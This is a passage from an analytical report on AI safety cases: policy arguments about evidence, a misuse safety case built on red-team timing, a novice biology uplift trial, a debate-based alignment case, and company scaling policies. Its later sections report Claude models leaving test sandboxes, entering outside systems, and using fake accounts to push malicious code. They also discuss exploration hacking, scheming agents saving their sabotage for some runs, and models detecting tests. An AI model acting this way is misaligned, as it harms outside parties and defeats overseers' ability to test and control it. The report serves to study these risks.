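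Arvind Narayanan, who advised on both editions of the Report, and Sayash Kapoor, who helped to write both, are well-known sceptics of long-range risk estimates. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they argue that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most cognitive work as well as people, is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, a safety case for such a system could not show that the risk is below a numerical threshold such as the one in ten million per year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The developer would need a threshold that testers can measure directly, such as a model's failure at a defined task, and an argument that performance on the task indicates how dangerous the model is.

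### Whether asking for evidence delays regulation

A government could read the Report, notice how many gaps in the evidence it identifies, and decide to wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting can stop the missing evidence from ever appearing. Stephen Casper also helped write both editions of the Report, coordinated the writing of the 2025 Consensus and was a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus.

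They start from the claim that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and the industry funds or conducts much of the research. A policymaker who acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect the problems that nobody had the means or the motive to study.

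Casper and colleagues then quote three pleas for more evidence without naming the speakers and invite readers to guess the subject. One comes from 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of the US Congress opposing an AI bill in California. The exercise shows that a demand for evidence can serve as a delaying tactic, but not that the people who made the demand in 2024 were wrong about AI.

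Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce evidence.

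They propose 15 measures of this kind, including registering models, reporting incidents and having third parties assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the UK only one, a government AI institute. None of the 15 is a safety case, but the distinction helps sort the ways a law could use one.

| What the law might require | Kind of rule | Is weak evidence a reason to wait? |
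|---|---|---|
| The developer writes a safety case and gives it to a regulator | Process | No, since writing it brings evidence to light |
| The developer publishes a version without sensitive details | Process | No, since outsiders can then find its weak points |
| The developer may not release the model until a reviewer accepts the case | Substantive | Possibly, since the rule can block a release |

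Their argument therefore supports requiring developers to write and disclose safety cases now. It gives much weaker support to letting a reviewer stop a release, the rule under which a safety case would directly affect deployment. Supporters of that stronger rule must argue separately that the danger justifies it, or that developers should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is unclear.

Casper and colleagues also explain why a voluntary safety case might omit the most important facts. Lawyers commonly warn companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent can use the documents in court. A company that records every weakness in its product may end up worse off than one that looks less closely. If the law required all developers to keep such records and let courts compare each developer's records with those of its peers, the careless company would lose that advantage.

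Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that 15 measures would burden developers, and they reply that major companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their claim that the cost of registering some models unnecessarily is "practically negligible" is less convincing, since they offer no estimate of it.

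Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted highly committal policies to meet a high standard of evidence. They call the article's proposed milestones too vague to use and object that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Yet Casper and Bommasani worked on the Report together, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. The two could agree on a summary of the evidence while disagreeing about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. An agreed text on AI risks therefore does not settle what standard of proof a safety case must meet.

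### Who has taken up the recommendations

Neither document includes a mechanism for getting anyone to adopt its findings. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge that this matters, writing that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone did not make companies act. Although they describe the Consensus as "not a policy document", they end by asking policymakers to set up reporting systems that generate evidence. This request is close to Casper's 2025 proposal, but they do not ask that release decisions depend on the evidence.

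The institutions that produced the documents have made the clearest use of them. Tegmark and colleagues drew on the first Report for the 2025 Consensus. A year later, the organisers cited the second Report to explain why the field needed another meeting, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange*. On its web page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), Singapore's AI Safety Institute presents the 2025 edition as a "living document" open to comment, which makes it an invitation to researchers rather than a work programme.

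Singapore has also cited the Consensus in diplomacy. In July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, its minister Josephine Teo presented the document as a response to how much remains unknown about AI risks (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention*). She listed it beside Singapore's guidelines on AI agents and its work on international testing standards, but did not say that either came out of it. The IMDA officials also recommend the Consensus to Southeast Asia, but they give the OECD's AI principles as an example of a source for the region's existing AI governance guides.

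Funding calls, budgets and laws that take their priorities from either document are harder to find. Bengio, Teo and the director of the UK AI Security Institute took part in a session at the Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Lee Tiedrich, a senior adviser to the Report, moderated and asked what it would take to turn its findings into tools that people around the world could use (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*).

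## Two published safety cases, step by step

In May 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations published two safety cases for hypothetical AI systems. In one, a developer argues that safeguards make its chatbot too slow to be useful to people who want to cause large-scale harm. In the other, a developer argues that debate training has made an AI agent honest enough to do research inside the company. Both cases assume a system that could do serious damage, so neither can use an inability argument.

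### The claim that safeguards hold back misuse

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI assistant that would give real help with a dangerous project if it answered every request. Their top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise expected harm by more than a threshold, T, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of damage per year. They give no value for T, so a developer would first have to turn the verbal risk levels in its safety framework, such as "high", into numbers.

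Three claims support the top claim:

- The assistant can raise this kind of risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- If the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its own procedures, the risk from that route stays below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. These definitions make the problem small enough to measure, but they leave out trained scientists, well-funded groups and any harm someone could cause in a few days. The claim about novices therefore has to cover many cases, and the only evidence Clymer and colleagues offer for it is expert judgement of capability test results.

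That judgement is harder to defend now than it was in 2025. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, and that they let expert users test far more designs than before. If AI helps experts as well, a developer needs a separate argument about experts, with different estimates of their skill, budget and patience.

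The hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens both requests and answers with classifiers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report weaknesses. It also retrains the system every 24 hours on the weaknesses it has found. These safeguards don't show how much risk remains, which is what Clymer and colleagues set out to establish. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as linking measurements of safeguards to decisions about release.

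### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer begins by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to harm, and they keep the requests from the staff who build the safeguards. Red team members then try to get the requested information from the assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the assistant would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red team member, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.

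Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer measures them separately. Testers learn when they would have been banned but continue working, and the developer adds the time another team needed to get around the identity checks. Testers receive a bonus for success and own no shares in the company, because shareholders might prefer that the tests find no problems.

An "uplift model" then converts hours into harm. Its basic formula for the expected damage in a year is:

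damage = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after a time *t*. The developer works out this damage for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, and the safety case requires it to be below T. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the assistant without safeguards. This must be a slip, because the text defines a separate curve for that case.)

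The model represents safeguards as added time. If a novice needs three months to work through a series of requests, plus three more to get them past the safeguards, their chance of success after six months is what it would have been after three without safeguards. In symbols, p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the rate at which a novice would make them without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the time spent on evasion.

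The following example shows the calculation with invented figures. Novices make 10 attempts a year, each successful attempt causes $10 billion in damage, and the developer sets T at $20 million a year. The red team finds that evasion takes as long as the useful work, which doubles the time needed. In the last column, evasion takes only half as long as the useful work, and the other assumptions stay the same.

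| Time a novice will invest | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Safeguards double the time | Safeguards add half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 80% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 15% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| **Expected damage per year** | | $65 million | $430 million | $80 million | $160 million |
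| **Added by the assistant** | | | $365 million | $15 million | $95 million |

With the safeguards as tested, the assistant adds $15 million a year and the developer can release it. If evasion takes half as long, the assistant adds $95 million, nearly five times the threshold. Halving the evasion time multiplies the result by more than six because success becomes much more likely with time, and because the uplift is a small difference between two larger numbers. One good shortcut that the red team missed could therefore reverse the decision.

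The number of attempts has a similar effect. Clymer and colleagues assume that this number is fixed and that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. But more people might also try if help were easy to get. If the assistant doubled the number of attempts in the example, the expected damage would again be $160 million and the assistant's share $95 million, even with the better safeguards.

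Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can choose each one cautiously. They also describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it better than no model. However, a developer that makes cautious assumptions at every step may hold back a harmless product.

### Responding after release

A safety case based on a fixed red-team result would soon go out of date, because far more people can look for weaknesses after release than before. The developer therefore adopts three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working throughout deployment, with access to anything a novice could find or buy. If estimated risk is heading above T, it corrects the problem within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

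Clymer and colleagues check whether reacting in a month is quick enough by simulating the sudden release of a method that defeats the safeguards for every request. Novices partway through an attempt then progress as fast as they would with no safeguards. In the example run, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that reacts in one month has two months to spare.

The one-month limit is arbitrary, and the three-month delay depends on the example's parameters. The delay exists because the imagined project takes months. If a person could cause harm within days, the developer would have no time to react. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work. They also assume that news of the method will not prompt anyone to start a new attempt.

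Restricting access works only if the developer still controls the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, points out that users of an open-weight model can trivially disable external safeguards such as filters. It says such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

Because the uplift model measures only marginal risk, open-weight models can also make a closed model look safer than it is. If a free open-weight model raised the existing risk in the invented example from $65 million to $80 million, the safeguarded assistant would add no further risk. Its safety case would therefore improve because the existing risk had risen.

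Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases, including AISI's earlier sketches, for starting too late. This criticism applies only partly to the misuse case, because its most detailed procedures apply after release. But the case still starts from a finished assistant. A developer that began the argument during design might, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data, which would make even a novice who got past every filter less likely to succeed.

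### What novices managed in a laboratory

The calculation depends on how much the assistant would help a novice if it had no safeguards. In the invented table, this help raises expected damage more than sixfold. The largest public test of such help in a real laboratory found a much smaller effect.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the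 tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to comparing the "no assistant" and "without safeguards" columns of the table.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

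Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially when so few people finish. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.32 for the core tasks (95% range 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). A large effect therefore looks unlikely for these people and models, but a moderate one remains possible.

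In the invented example, the estimate for the core tasks means that an assistant without safeguards would add about $21 million to the existing $65 million in damage. At the top of the range, it would add $88 million, and at the bottom it would reduce the damage. The $20 million threshold lies inside that range, so the trial could not establish whether the assistant needs safeguards.

The work was also easier than in a real attempt in some respects, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they could study only during sessions, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More practised users might have got better help.

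The most serious limitation is the age of the models. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

How much this matters depends on why AI helped so little. If the obstacle was manual skill, which people learn by practice, better written advice might change little. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate on the same kind of question. At least part of the obstacle has therefore shrunk since the trial, and the upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to current models.

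Results from computer-based tasks also point to larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed experts as well as novices with only the internet. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group across eight sets of tasks. These tasks did not include the physical work.

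That omission can be important. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet o3 was among the models that gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. A developer that estimated the success curve from question-and-answer tests alone could be far too pessimistic about 2025 models, but the same gap may not exist for newer ones.

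Companies still rely on tests of planning. Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection ran a small trial to find out whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the small sample and one significant outlier meant that Reflection could conclude only that neither model gave material help. But a small sample is also weak evidence for that. Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

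Even with a precise measure of uplift, a developer would still have to estimate how laboratory success translates into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. If every chance of success rose fivefold, the uplift model would multiply the risk from novices by five. Both could be right, since novices with AI would account for only some human-caused outbreaks, but a developer has to specify which risk T limits.

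### Which links in the misuse case have support

The misuse case needs results from several of the research priorities in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues connect safety cases with structured risk assessment, verification (which includes red-teaming) and monitoring. They do not connect safety cases with uplift studies, risk thresholds or robustness to attack, although the calculation in the misuse case needs all three.

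| Link in the misuse case | Singapore priority | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices on one route add risk | Threat models and structured risk assessment | Expert judgement, under pressure from newer agents |
| The assistant's effect without safeguards | Uplift studies | One large laboratory trial, on mid-2025 models |
| The time that safeguards cost a novice | Red-teaming and robustness to attack | Many tests, but no dependable upper limit on the risk |
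| The highest acceptable risk | Practical risk thresholds | No agreed value |
| A response before risk passes T | Monitoring and incident response | A simulation with example figures |

The link between red-teaming and real attackers has the most test data, but it also needs the strongest evidence, because the safety case works only if the red team's result is an upper limit on the risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues treat such results as typically only a lower limit, since red teams miss flaws. They cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in public use. They also report that developers have greatly increased the effort an attack requires, which is the quantity the uplift model uses. It is therefore easier for a developer to show that its safeguards have improved than to show that they are good enough.

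The tests also have to show how the assistant behaves in ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. By 2026, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, the testing organisation Apollo Research had found so much evaluation awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. In the misuse case, the danger would be a model that refuses a tester's request and then helps a novice with the same one. A developer would now need direct evidence that its model does not do this, in addition to a general view of what models can do.

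### Debate as a method of oversight

The misuse case treats the AI system as a tool that people use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a system that might itself act against its developer. They make a trustworthiness argument, which they call an alignment safety case, for a system slightly more capable than people.

Developers often train AI by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This fails when people can't tell which answers are good. A human judge might prefer a false research result because it is well written, and rewarding that result would train the system to produce more like it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to give accurate feedback in such cases.

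In a debate, two AI systems argue about the right answer and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. Suppose one AI writes a paper reporting that a new training method works, but the paper is too long and technical for the judge to check. Its opponent says that one experiment compared the method with a badly configured alternative. The two systems argue about that experiment, then perhaps about a single setting in it, until the judge only has to settle a small question. Developers reward the winner, so both systems should learn to expose false claims and avoid making them.

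A debate follows a single line of argument and reply, out of the vast number that a full examination would cover. Buhl and colleagues compare it to the board game Go, where one game between strong players is evidence of who is better even though it leaves out nearly all possible moves. The comparison holds only if the debaters are good enough to choose the line of argument that matters.

The method has some theoretical support. With ideal debaters that have unlimited computing power, a judge with modest resources can reach correct answers even when checking a solution directly might take exponentially long. Real systems have limited computing power, and nobody has shown that the result still holds for them.

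In experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. So far the benefit has not carried over to cases where debaters and judges have the same or nearly the same information. This is a problem for oversight, because a very capable AI may have the same documents as its judge but understand them better.

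### From a good debate to honest research

Buhl and colleagues apply debate to an AI agent that does AI research for its developer. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The main fear is that the agent might sabotage the research by faking data or hiding errors that lead the developer to build unsafe systems later.

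The safety case has to establish four claims in order:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during deployment.
4. In this setting, the remaining mistakes cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Playing well here means that training reaches an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy. A developer can observe that further training brings little improvement, but the debaters might only have settled into mediocre play. Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof that efficient players of the game exist, and then evidence that ordinary training would find them. For the second, they can offer only a result about much simpler games.

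A model might also prevent training from finding the best strategy by avoiding certain moves, so that it never receives the reward that would reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking. For example, a model might hold back a strong counterargument because it does not want people to know the argument. The developer therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which would show that the model has not passed up large rewards. They suggest several approaches, such as training another model to predict what further exploration would bring, but they do not know how to obtain robust guarantees and call this a major gap. They think exploration hacking is the main danger at this stage, though they describe this view as "mostly a hunch".

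The claim that good play produces correct answers also needs two steps, because nobody can check the answers directly. The developer imagines a process, too large to run in practice, that explores every branch of the argument and consults a judge at the end of each. The developer then has to show that a short debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process usually gives correct answers.

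Short debates can fail when a debater makes an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate with the computing power available. The full tree would expose the flaw, but the short debate might end in a draw. Buhl and colleagues hoped to solve this with a new form of debate, which was unpublished when they wrote. In it, a "prover" breaks its claim into smaller ones and an "estimator" assigns a probability to each. The rewards should make obfuscation a losing strategy.

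The new form adds the condition that small changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the final answer. If a question fails this condition, the system returns no answer. That is safe, but the system would be useless for research if it happened often. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for this condition blank in their diagram.

Even the full tree gives correct answers only if its judges are reliable. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases will not, and a debater may learn to exploit them. Developers can compare judges' decisions with known answers in mathematics, though people who judge proofs well may still misjudge research plans. A debater could also use a word in different senses on different branches, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice. The prover-estimator form of debate does not penalise this inconsistency,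 although other forms do. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

After release, the agent will meet questions unlike those in training, and it may stop behaving well once training ends. The proposed remedy is to continue training throughout deployment, with debates assessing every answer and action and the developer regularly retraining the system on the results. This is the easiest of the four claims to argue, but it still requires the developer to keep the process running correctly and prevent the agent from interfering with it.

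Everything then depends on how much damage the remaining mistakes could do. Buhl and colleagues give the possible loss, compared with a fully aligned system, as growing no faster than:

ρk√T + ρε′T

In this formula, *T* is the number of decisions (not the risk threshold of the misuse case), *ρ* is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the delay before retraining, and *ε′* is the fraction of mistakes that debate fails to prevent. Four times as many decisions only double the loss from delay, but the loss from mistakes grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The loss from mistakes therefore dominates in a long deployment, and faster retraining cannot make up for a poor debate game.

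In another invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and makes a bad choice in 1% of them, or 10 on average. Threat modelling suggests that successful sabotage needs at least 30 bad actions. If mistakes occur independently, fewer than one run in a million will contain that many, so the developer can accept the error rate in this setting.

But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in most runs and save its bad actions for the others, rather than spread them at random. Over 100 runs, an error rate of 1% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 33 runs. The argument therefore needs the runs to be separate. Buhl and colleagues rely mainly on resetting the datacentre, but they recognise that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because they reason in the same way. As a further barrier, another version of the model debates each finished paper several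 times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

### What the debate case still lacks

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They group the missing work into five areas: better forms of debate, experiments on whether debate works in practice, protection against exploration hacking, settings where a few mistakes could be disastrous, and the link between honest answers and aligned behaviour.

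Two of the four claims would fail in high-stakes settings, where a single action can cause a catastrophe. Retraining afterwards would come too late, and a low average error rate does little to rule out one catastrophic error. Developers could not use this safety case for an agent that controls a power grid, for example. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many possible actions and debating them before the agent takes one, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

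The sketch calls a system honest if it gives correct answers, which is weaker evidence of alignment than the word "honest" suggests. An agent could write only true sentences and still mislead its readers by leaving out an important result or directing the company towards a useless line of research. Debates about whether a paper contains false claims would not catch this. The developer can also run debates about the agent's individual actions, which Buhl and colleagues think reduces the problem without removing it.

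Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite the sketch under scalable oversight and state that such techniques can form part of a safety case. The sketch also draws on other Singapore priorities. According to the sketch, exploration guarantees will very likely need new methods of examining a model's internals, which makes interpretability research important, and the limited setting depends on work on confining agents. Confinement is easier to support with evidence, because engineers can test whether a datacentre is offline. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues find it unclear whether newer interpretability techniques have much practical value beyond simpler ones.

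They warn that debate, too, might not scale to superhuman systems. Methods for overseeing very capable AI can also help a company build systems that people could not monitor, so research on these methods may not be a net gain for safety. They see the AI overseers' unverified alignment as a central gap, and this gap grows as companies use AI to supervise their own research. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues presented an AI researcher inside a company as a hypothetical case. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus described developers using their internal models across the organisation, including to build new models and automate safety testing.

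## Safety cases in companies' release decisions

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to assess in writing whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind calls the document a safety case, OpenAI calls it a Safeguards Report, and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports. At all three companies, insiders decide whether the argument is good enough.

### What the three companies promise to argue

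The table compares Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff must write it | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | A model reaches "High" capability in a tracked field | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
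| What they must argue | Safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | How much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it |
| Who decides | An internal governance body | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If the argument is inadequate | No general release | No deployment | A delay is compulsory only in two special situations |

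Google DeepMind's procedure is the closest to the one Buhl and colleagues proposed, because a safety case must be accepted before a model's general release. The company introduced this requirement in February 2025 and extended it that September to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed deployment only if a model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version replaced that score with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

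In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, a firmer promise than it makes now. Since October 2024, it had also required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic said safety case methods partly inspired the new process.

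Anthropic soon found the affirmative case difficult to make. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. The old promise now appears only as a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP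 v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The industry recommendations resemble a demand for safety cases. At each of four thresholds, a developer should make a "strong argument" that a particular catastrophe will not follow. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI (AI with aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. For misalignment, the developer should argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. At first, it may be enough to argue that the systems are incapable of such sabotage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will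 probably also need restrictions on its models, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive.

Anthropic expects to meet the misalignment standard itself but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also concedes that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument. It suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

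For now, Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make that decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, learn of it afterwards. They have to approve a Risk Report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that the public could not assess its conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times.

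If its safety argument is inadequate, Anthropic must delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Otherwise, Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to. The current policy therefore calls for a fuller argument than earlier versions did but attaches fewer consequences to it.

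### The argument behind Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. In the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The card presents this part of the assessment as an update to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, so the argument for releasing Mythos 5.2 starts in that report.

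The practice of writing these reports was about a year old. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had assessed the models in use in summer 2025 as practice for later obligations, and found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the report ran to 186 pages and covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, only the misalignment part sets out its argument formally. That part makes eight claims about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

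| Claim in the August report | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Trustworthiness |
| Severe misalignment that is hidden and pervasive is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
| Expected harm from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Trustworthiness |
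| Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguard |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment | Safeguard |
| The list of threats is sufficient | Completeness |
| The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A separate threat |

The weaker of Anthropic's two safeguard claims is that the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe if a model were secretly misaligned in everything it did. The conclusion that risk is low therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

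Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment, which tests how they behave. Alone, none of the four supports a rating stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent. If the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both rely on models behaving well in tests, a fault in the tests would weaken both.

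The most striking new evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from a sandbox, a closed environment for running a model, that testers had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had scored 3.3%, so nearly all the improvement came before Mythos 5.2. These figures measure how often the models crossed a boundary in testing, not the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on what a model can reach and whether anyone stops it.

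Real incidents had already changed Anthropic's rating. In June, Anthropic (2026) put the alignment risk of Mythos 5 at "very low". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then described four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

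A separate incident occurred during testing by AISI, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

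By September, the system card for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk "low rather than very low", which Anthropic attributed to its greater uncertainty after the incidents. This is how a safety case should work after release, and it is an exception to the Key Update's finding that even leading firms often fail to connect incidents to their safety documents. But the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold between "very low" and "low" for permitting a release, so Anthropic could change the rating without changing its plans.

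### Biology and automated research

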